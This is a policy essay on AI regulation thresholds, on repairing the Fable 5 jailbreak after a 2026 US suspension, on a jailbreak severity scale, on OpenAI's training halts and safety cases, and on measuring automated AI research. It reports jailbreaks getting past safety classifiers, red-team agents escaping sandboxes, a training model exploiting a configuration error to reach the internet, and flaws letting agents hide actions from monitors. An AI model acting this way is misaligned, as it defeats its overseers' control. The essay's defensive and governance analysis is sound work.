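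Postponement also changes how companies treat the next deadline. Those that spent money preparing for August 2026 gained little over competitors that had waited. If companies expect another delay, waiting becomes the sensible choice, and few may be prepared when a regulator later announces a firm date. A late definition can therefore reduce how much companies prepare for other rules too.

### When a definition comes too early

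A definition set early can also go wrong, as the EU's compute threshold shows. Legislators settled on 10²⁵ operations when very few models had used that much computation, the first being GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold by June 2025. They came from 12 developers, which was still within the 5 to 15 companies that the drafters of the EU code had assumed, but the threshold was starting to cover ordinary models as well as the exceptional ones it was meant for.

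The threshold can also become too high, because developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability as training methods improve. If the amount needed fell by half every year (an invented rate), a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations three years later using an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁴, which is well below the threshold. The Commission could still bring the newer model under the strictest duties, but someone would first have to notice it.

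Legislators can't correct both errors by changing the threshold. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the small, capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. The threshold in California and New York is ten times higher and covers far fewer models. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, this higher threshold would take about 20 months longer to cover too many ordinary models, but it would still miss the small, capable ones.

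These thresholds were easier to plan for than most capability thresholds, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts and can tell well ahead whether a model will be covered. A wrong classification also does fairly little harm. A developer covered by mistake has to write documents and run assessments, whereas an over-strict capability threshold could block legitimate research.

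### Acting before the evidence is complete

If officials set a threshold before they understand the danger, they may burden harmless models or measure the wrong thing. But if they wait for solid evidence, that evidence may come from an attack. Writers on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma. It is especially hard when models improve quickly, because a careful study can be out of date by the time it appears.

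California's governor requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report proposes that policymakers use evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, instead of relying only on harms that have already happened. It also favours rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to publish test results and report incidents. A regulator could adopt such rules before it knew where to set a capability threshold, then use what it learned to set one.

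Early choices can be hard to undo, as Bommasani and colleagues illustrate with the design of the internet. They take this as a reason to assess risks early, while a design can still change. It is just as much a reason to be careful with early thresholds, since companies and officials will build their procedures around the first number. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want a way to revise thresholds over time, and to replace the measure itself when changing the number wouldn't be enough. That would suit the compute thresholds, because their problems come mostly from the measure.

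The report shows how quickly the evidence changes. The final version appeared in June 2025, nine months after the governor's request, and lists OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the most capable models of March 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was finding thousands of zero-days. Nine months was reasonable for a report of this scope, but with a doubling time of 4.7 months, it is almost two doublings.

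#### What a provisional threshold would cost

Whether a provisional threshold is worthwhile depends on how much work would need redoing if it proves wrong and how dangerous it is to wait for a better one. The figures below are again invented and continue the example with 4.7-month doublings.

The regulator can adopt a provisional threshold for biology at month 2 or a well-researched one at month 24. Preparing the safeguards costs the developer $30 million. The provisional threshold has a 50% chance of proving wrong, in which case the developer has to redo $20 million of the work, so the expected cost of rework is $10 million. With the provisional threshold, the safeguards are ready at month 8, about six months before the first model crosses the threshold. If the regulator waits, models above the threshold go without the safeguards for 15.9 months.

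At Larch's limit of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of an attack over 15.9 months is about 1.3 in 10,000. If each life is valued at $10 million, the thousand deaths in such an attack would cost $10 billion, and the expected loss from waiting is about $1.3 million. That is much less than the $10 million expected cost of rework, so on these figures the regulator should wait.

Waiting becomes the worse choice once the unprotected models' average risk is about seven and a half times the limit. That is plausible, because their abilities would keep growing throughout the 15.9 months and nobody would be filtering their answers. But a provisional threshold isn't worth adopting for every danger. The case for one is strongest where models are improving fast, an attack would be very destructive, and most of the preparation would still be useful if the threshold were later reworded.

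The calculation leaves out some harms on both sides. An early filter that is too strict frustrates legitimate users every day it operates. An attack could do damage that can't be measured in money, and the public might reasonably pay extra to avoid it.

A developer can loosen an unnecessary filter in a day if the rules allow it, but needs months to build a missing one. This difference favours acting early only if officials are willing to relax a threshold that proves too strict. They may not be, because they would be blamed if an attack followed. Setting a review date in advance would help, since officials would then have to defend keeping the threshold as well as changing it.

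Officials should review the threshold early enough for the developer to act on the result. In the example, the developer finishes preparing at month 8, and the first model crosses the threshold at month 14.1. If officials reviewed the threshold at month 8 and changed it completely, the developer would have 6.1 months to repeat six months of work. If they made the same change at month 12, the developer would be about four months short.

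## Who decides when a problem has been fixed?

A threshold set early enough gives people time to build safeguards. Eventually someone finds a way around one of them, and somebody has to decide when the fix is good enough. The developer usually decides, but in June 2026 the US government made that decision for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It has not published the test it used.

### Why a repair is hard to judge

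Standards for repairs are less developed than thresholds partly because a repair has to meet several demands that often conflict. It has to reduce the remaining risk enough without burdening legitimate users too much, and it has to keep working against people trying to defeat it.

The remaining risk depends on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose the patch to Larch's filter stops the student's trick 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent. An attacker would have about a 10% chance of getting through in ten tries and a 63% chance in a hundred. The patch might be adequate if the developer closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, but close to useless if it doesn't.

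A patch can inconvenience many users even when its error rate looks small. If Larch receives ten million harmless requests a day and the patch raises wrongful refusals from 1% to 1.5%, Larch will refuse another 50,000 harmless requests daily. If the patch also stops 20 more dangerous requests a day, that is 2,500 additional wrongful refusals for each dangerous request stopped. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 20 requests would have caused.

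Nobody can be sure how long a repair will hold, because attackers improve. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a rapid shift in attackers' favour in early 2026. In January, Anthropic reported that a defence had survived 1,700 hours of attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A repair that passed testing in January might not have passed in April, although the GPT-5.5 result doesn't show that Anthropic's defence had failed, since it involved another company's model.

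Existing rules give little detail on how to decide when a problem has been fixed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for safeguards, the White House Accord includes a promise that companies will fix the problems they find, and the EU can demand corrective measures, but none of these includes a measurable test of success.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

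Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests about hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

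Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached US officials. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that used export-control powers to bar every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

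The government's reasons are known mostly from other people's reports. CNAS writes that the administration attributed the discovery to a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. CNAS also mentions researchers at several companies besides Amazon, whom Anthropic's account leaves out. If officials believed that anyone who knew the jailbreak could use Fable 5 to prepare cyberattacks, acting on incomplete evidence was defensible.

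Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It describes the flaws as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested older and smaller models, and some from competitors, on the same material. Several found the same flaws, and every model could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak, because applying that standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did accept that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

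Anthropic's tests are good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained but weaker evidence of what else the same method might have unlocked, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer. Amazon had little to gain from exaggerating, because it had already invested $13 billion in Anthropic and might add $20 billion, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*.

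Anthropic and the Commerce Department also judged the model by different standards. Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in single exchanges within hours, and had extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. CNAS notes that Anthropic reported this itself. Anthropic had released the model on the view that narrow jailbreaks were inevitable, and tolerable as long as nobody found a universal one. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department apparently decided that a single jailbreak was enough to justify withdrawing the model.

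### The unpublished condition for its return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so those users still get a response.

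The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Officials have not published the condition that Anthropic met. At least three things had changed by 30 June: Anthropic had a new classifier, CAISI had tested it, and the company had made several promises to the government. These included earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for official research. Any of these three changes might have been decisive. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, reports only that the decision followed several weeks of discussions about limiting misuse. Jacobs quotes President Trump as saying of Anthropic's chief executive, "He responded very responsibly." That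 suggests the company's conduct may have counted alongside the test results, though one remark is weak evidence.

The public knows CAISI's verdict only through Anthropic, so it doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic writes that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that "they are extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, takes "they" to mean the new safeguards. If it means both, CAISI praised safeguards that the government had just found inadequate, and its verdict can't explain why the model was acceptable on 30 June but not on 12 June.

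The repair is also hard to reconcile with either side's account. If Anthropic was right that many other models could do the same thing, the new classifier removed very little risk while causing some of programmers' requests to be refused. If the government was right that the jailbreak was dangerous, blocking one reported technique is a weak test of the repair, much like patching Larch's filter against a single student's trick. CAISI may have tried many variations, but it hasn't published what it tried or what would have counted as a failure.

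Mythos 5 seems to have returned on different grounds, with the government apparently caring about who was using it. Anthropic mentions no new filter for the model, and according to Poireault, the approved organisations operate or defend critical infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more Glasswing partners, and that it was unclear whether the EU would join.

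### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Much of the dispute concerned how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a shared scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

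Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported Anthropic's publication of the scale on 3 July. On 22 November, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. As Anthropic explains it, the assessor adds up scores for four things:

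- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- how many different hacking tasks it works on;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The total score sets a minimum level. An assessor may raise that level, for example if the flaw will take a long time to patch, but may not lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to get a rating reduced afterwards, although an optimistic developer could still score each item low at the start.

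If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5's jailbreak belongs at that level. Officials who thought it gave attackers something new would have had to score the other three items too, and could have reached a much higher level. The scale wouldn't have ended the argument in June, but it would have reduced much of it to whether other widely available models can do the same thing, which CAISI could check.

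The comparison with existing tools has the weakness described earlier for capability thresholds. Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been rated serious, but the same behaviour rates zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. That makes sense for one old flaw. But if several companies' models improve at hacking at the same time, jailbreaks that unlock this growing ability could keep scoring low on all of them.

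A severity rating also doesn't show that a repair has worked. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, but doesn't specify what would allow a suspended model to return. Its partners could fairly easily add a criterion by having someone attack the repaired model and rate any jailbreaks that still work. For example, a model might return once none rated above CJS-1 remained.

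CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency rate each reported jailbreak. They would reproduce it, look for variations and try it on other developers' models. CNAS's four criteria largely overlap with Anthropic's, but they also include whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long autonomous task or works only in a single exchange. CNAS wants the response to match the risk, ranging from patching the jailbreak, to changing the safeguards more widely or checking users' identity, to cutting off public access. In June the government went almost straight to cutting off public access.

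### When the developer sets its own condition

OpenAI halted work of its own accord twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and decided for itself when to start again.

The first halt followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately and let that work resume once it met new requirements for isolation and monitoring. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

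Some of the conditions were specific. Under the rules OpenAI described on 18 August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended, and didn't specify how much would be enough. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

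The second halt began on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, which left the judgement entirely to OpenAI.

Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The public learned about three weeks later what had satisfied OpenAI, from an account reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had barred its training systems from the internet and set teams of AI agents to break out of them. At first the agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. These early failures make the test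 more convincing than if the defences had passed at the first attempt.

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI claimed only that its agents had found no way to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. That wording leaves open the possibility that they found a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. Stopping them quickly would then matter a great deal. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account of its safety practices, describes a control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of a command.

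Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

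OpenAI's method is sound within its limits, and the company disclosed more about its tests than the government did about Fable 5. But each day of a pause lets competitors gain on OpenAI, so it has a reason to decide early that a problem is fixed. The company has asked for common standards partly because of this competitive pressure, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Under its proposal of 30 November, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before building more powerful systems. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this requirement and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

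### Safety cases

On 28 September, while its training was still halted, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

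A safety case, an alternative to fixed thresholds, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. The use matters because a model that is safe for vetted scientists may not be safe for the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which still leaves the question of how much risk is tolerable.

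In a safety case for Larch, the developer might conclude that the public version can't meaningfully help a novice make a pathogen. That conclusion could rest on three claims, each needing its own evidence: the filter blocks dangerous questions, staff catch people who keep trying, and nobody can steal the weights. When the student gets past the filter, the evidence that it blocks dangerous questions no longer holds, but the evidence about the weights is unaffected. The developer then knows what it has to prove again before it can rely on the conclusion, which it wouldn't know from a general promise to fix problems.

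Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as examples. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and the run would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Multiple vetoes make it harder for one manager to push a run through, but all the veto holders work for OpenAI.

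Under the guidelines, developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to generate training data or grade other models. If they repair only the original, the bad behaviour could survive in models that learned from it. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so that investigators can work out what went wrong.

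The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't have applied to a jailbreak in a released product like Fable 5. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own work and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it's unclear how often it does. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the September proposals would be enough but thought carrying them out in full would be a vast improvement.

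OpenAI has since published a post calling for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence and minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

### What a written standard would need

The Fable 5 case gives a fairly good idea of what such a standard would have to contain, because so much of it was missing in that case. The requirements in the last column are examples.

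| Element | Fable 5 in June 2026 | What a written standard could require |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the fault | No details in the letter; verbal evidence | A confidential written report that the developer can reproduce |
| Severity | Disputed | A rating on a published scale, by someone other than the developer |
| Interim measure | Both models withdrawn for everyone | The mildest measure that contains the danger |
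| Test of the repair | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked; CAISI's criteria unpublished | A maximum success rate for new attacks as well as the reported one |
| Cost to users | More harmless requests refused; no rate published | A limit on the increase, measured on ordinary requests |
| Duration | Continued monitoring by Anthropic | A new test after a fixed period, or when a stronger attack appears |
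| Decision | Commerce lifted the controls; reasons unpublished | A named official, a deadline and published reasons |

The interim measure might have made the most difference to the public. Fable 5 could already fall back on a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so the government could have let it keep running on condition that Anthropic sent every request about computer security to Opus 4.8 until the repair was ready. That would have frustrated security staff and some programmers, but most other users would hardly have noticed. It would also have addressed the jailbreak more directly than an order about nationality, since an American could have used the same jailbreak.

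A percentage from testing a fix means little without the number and variety of attempts behind it. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. They would need about 3,000 such attempts to show that it is below 0.1%. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of attempts behind its 99% figure. Any such figure also covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of, which is a good reason to include testers who haven't seen the patch.

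Outside researchers can keep testing after the model returns if they have somewhere to report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that developers need effective reporting channels, and mentions research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 and is forming a team to monitor its main channels around the clock. Under a written standard, a sufficiently serious report could reopen the case automatically, without first having to reach an official some other way.

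CAISI or an independent verifier could run the tests, but whoever decides also needs a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the model stays off the market until officials act, an overworked agency can block a harmless product indefinitely. If it returns automatically, a developer could get a dangerous model back on the market because the testers ran out of time. The rule could depend on the severity rating, so that a model with a low rating returns by default and one with a high rating stays off until someone has signed off on its return.

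## Who prepares for thresholds not yet reached?

A remediation standard is useful once a model exists and something has gone wrong with it. Before that, people can only prepare, and they don't all need the same information. Developers build filters and protect weights. Governments recruit testers and plan for emergencies. Hospitals, banks and software maintainers have to defend themselves against whatever those measures fail to stop.

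A developer needs to know the capability threshold and how strong its safeguards must be. A government evaluator needs to know the threshold and the test that detects it, so it can decide whether to hire virologists or hackers. A hospital can do very little with this information. Its IT manager would learn nothing useful from hearing that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 security challenges. But if someone told her that by next spring attackers may need hours instead of weeks to exploit a newly announced flaw, she would know to replace the machines she can't update quickly.

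| Who prepares | What they need to know | If only developers know it | If only regulators know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The capability and the required safeguard | They can build early, but can also change the target | They find out late, perhaps after training the model |
| Governments | The capability, the test and the likely harm | They hire and plan by guesswork | They can prepare, if they have the staff |
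| Third parties | The kind of attack and a rough date | They depend on the developer's warning | They depend on an official's warning |

Third parties are badly placed to prepare either way. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a summary for people who run university computer systems, says the June order on hacking creates no new obligations for higher education. That is true, but many universities run hospitals and research networks, and because the threshold is classified, their staff have no particular attack or date to plan for.

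The US government's new Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, could warn critical infrastructure providers. It will consult them, as well as consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). But it also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026), so providers may wait some time for anything specific.

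### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better ones. It doesn't injure anyone by itself, but it leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. In the earlier example, models were 14.1 months away from a hacking threshold and the safeguards took six months to prepare, so a definition written immediately would leave 8.1 months of slack. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, models would cross the threshold in about seven months, and the slack would shrink to about one month.

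Several developers expect this to happen, but none of the laws described earlier defines it. The available definitions come from the developers and measure different things.

The threshold in Anthropic's framework is a sustained twofold speed-up in AI progress, regardless of how the AI contributes. In September 2026 the company began publishing an index of how much of its research Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI was doing.

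The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution by itself.

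OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, the company wants an "automated AI researcher" that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. OpenAI defines this goal as a type of system and gives no figure for how much the system must achieve or how much supervision is allowed.

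Whether OpenAI can say it has built its promised intern depends heavily on how the promise was worded. In the preceding six months, according to the company's own data, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI could still claim to have built its intern, because the definition allows for human direction. If it had promised an intern that could work unaided, it would probably have missed its September deadline on the same evidence, though the newest agents may be better than the six-month figure suggests.

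By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were also getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day a person worked, far more than a twofold increase in labour hours. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as these hours, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate become bottlenecks. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

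#### The same facts under different definitions

Anthropic's 26% figure isn't enough to tell whether its research is going twice as fast. Suppose, as a simplification, that the shares in its index were shares of working time, and that Claude does the 26% it leads ten times as fast as people did. If nothing else speeds up, a project that used to take 100 days now takes 74 days plus 2.6, so the company is 1.3 times as fast. Even if Claude finished its share instantly, the company would be only 1.35 times as fast.

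But Claude also collaborates on roughly 64% of the work. If that part goes twice as fast, the project takes 10 days of unassisted work, 32 days of joint work and 2.6 days of work led by Claude. The total is 44.6 days, a speed-up of 2.2. The index would be 26% in both cases, but the company could pass a twofold test only in this one, and only if the gain lasted.

Two invented companies show how far the definitions can come apart. The speed-ups in the table are for AI progress as a whole.

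| Company | Share of work AI leads | Sustained twofold speed-up | Automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: AI helps with every task under close direction, and progress is 2.5 times as fast | 0% | Yes | No |
| Birch: AI runs whole projects under supervision, but experiments wait for chips, and progress is 1.2 times as fast | 80% | No | Yes |

Alder's models will arrive sooner, so it is the more urgent problem for anyone preparing for the next hacking threshold. Birch is more worrying for human control because its staff no longer follow most of the work in detail. A regulator would have to measure both the speed of progress and the share of the work that people still direct, because adopting only one of these definitions would miss one of the companies.

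It would also need someone other than Claude to check the ratings. Claude models might overrate or underrate Claude's contribution, and the published percentage would look equally precise either way. Rechecking would not be very expensive. If human specialists rated a random 300 of the sampled tasks and found Claude leading 26% of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. That is enough to distinguish 26% from 10%, but not from 23%. The specialists would still depend on Anthropic for complete records.

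### What a regulator could prepare today

The most urgent job is to record how fast research is progressing now. Nobody can show that the pace has doubled without a baseline, and a developer asked in 2028 to reconstruct its 2026 pace could choose a flattering one. A regulator could ask developers to keep these records without first deciding what level of automation is dangerous.

OpenAI has already made part of the case for this by calling for a legal requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, while OpenAI sorts its agents' work using Epoch AI's classification of research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. A regulator could ask each company to report using both, which would at least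 show whether AI "leads" at Anthropic mostly in writing code or in choosing what to study.

Public tests can't replace such reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. The company argues that such tests cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the developers. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its staff.

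Government testers would need to prepare for the volume of agent activity as well as the subject. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or roughly 20,000 in the month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. An agency that planned to read all the logs would be overwhelmed, so it would need its own software for choosing which transcripts to read. It could develop that software now on samples from developers.

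Emergency planners can learn from what happened when OpenAI restricted its own work. On 7 August it moved Astra into more secure research systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Its researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total allocation across all models in that work fell by only about 2%.

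That was enough for OpenAI, which wanted to contain one model. But an order to pause only the dangerous model would barely slow a company's research if the company could spend the same computing power on its next most capable model. A government that wanted to slow automated research would have to decide in advance what a company could do with the freed computing power. It can write that rule into a draft order now, before it knows which model the order will name.

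American agencies may not get new powers for any of this soon. Ghaffary reports that in September President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. The agencies could still ask both companies to share records voluntarily, since both say they intend to keep publishing their measurements.

### The federal definition of "super intelligence"

The same president has ordered a legal definition that might have helped. Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gives the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The only consultation the order cites is a poll on the president's social media account, in which 65% of more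 than 50,000 votes favoured the name.

The 60 days ended on 28 November, and no definition seems to have become public by early December. Kratsios may still have delivered one. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order requires him only to send his proposal to the president and does not say whether the public will see it. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report from late November, describes a plan to make the Securities and Exchange Commission require the new name, but doesn't mention a new definition.

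For now the new name means what "artificial intelligence" already meant in federal law, which is broad enough to include software that recommends films. That definition doesn't help anyone prepare for automated research, because it doesn't distinguish a dangerous level of ability from an ordinary one. Kratsios could propose a narrower one, since the order calls for him to consider whether his definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, but only Congress could put it into law.

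The renaming may make a useful definition harder to write. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) explains that "superintelligence" was already a term of art, usually meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used it in roughly that sense when they proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The word could now refer to both a spam filter and what some legislators want to ban. Anyone drafting a threshold would do better to describe the ability than to use the word.

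The Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force isn't filling the gap either. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six aims, including organising criminal and civil cases, recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on prosecutions. Prosecutors mostly act after someone has misused a model, so the task force is preparing to punish harm more than to prevent it.

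### Novel biological weapons

Larch's threshold concerned a known pathogen. Anthropic has a separate threshold, CB-2, for novel chemical or biological weapons, and declared in September 2026 that its models had not reached it. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology is similar.

Outsiders have to prepare differently for a new pathogen than for a known one. Hospitals can stock a vaccine or drug against a known pathogen, and companies that make DNA to order can check customers' requests against a list of known pathogens. Neither measure works against a pathogen nobody has seen, so health authorities would need more general defences, such as protective equipment, better ventilation, laboratories that look for unfamiliar genetic sequences, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

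None of this depends much on the exact wording of CB-2, and most of it would also help in a natural pandemic. But the timing matters, because "not reached" could mean that the danger is three months or ten years away, and a health ministry would spend its money differently in each case.

There is little sign that anyone outside the company is preparing for CB-2 in particular. The June executive order's classified tests cover only hacking. The White House Accord mentions biological threats, but its timetable concerns how the companies organise themselves. For instance, each signatory aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. The committee may find that its company watches carefully for biological dangers, but the review won't supply anyone with protective masks.

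Europe comes closer, because the EU code requires developers to estimate when they will reach their next biological tier. But those developers answer to the AI Office, which doesn't run hospitals or order vaccines. The estimate would be much more useful if the office passed a summary to the health authorities that do.

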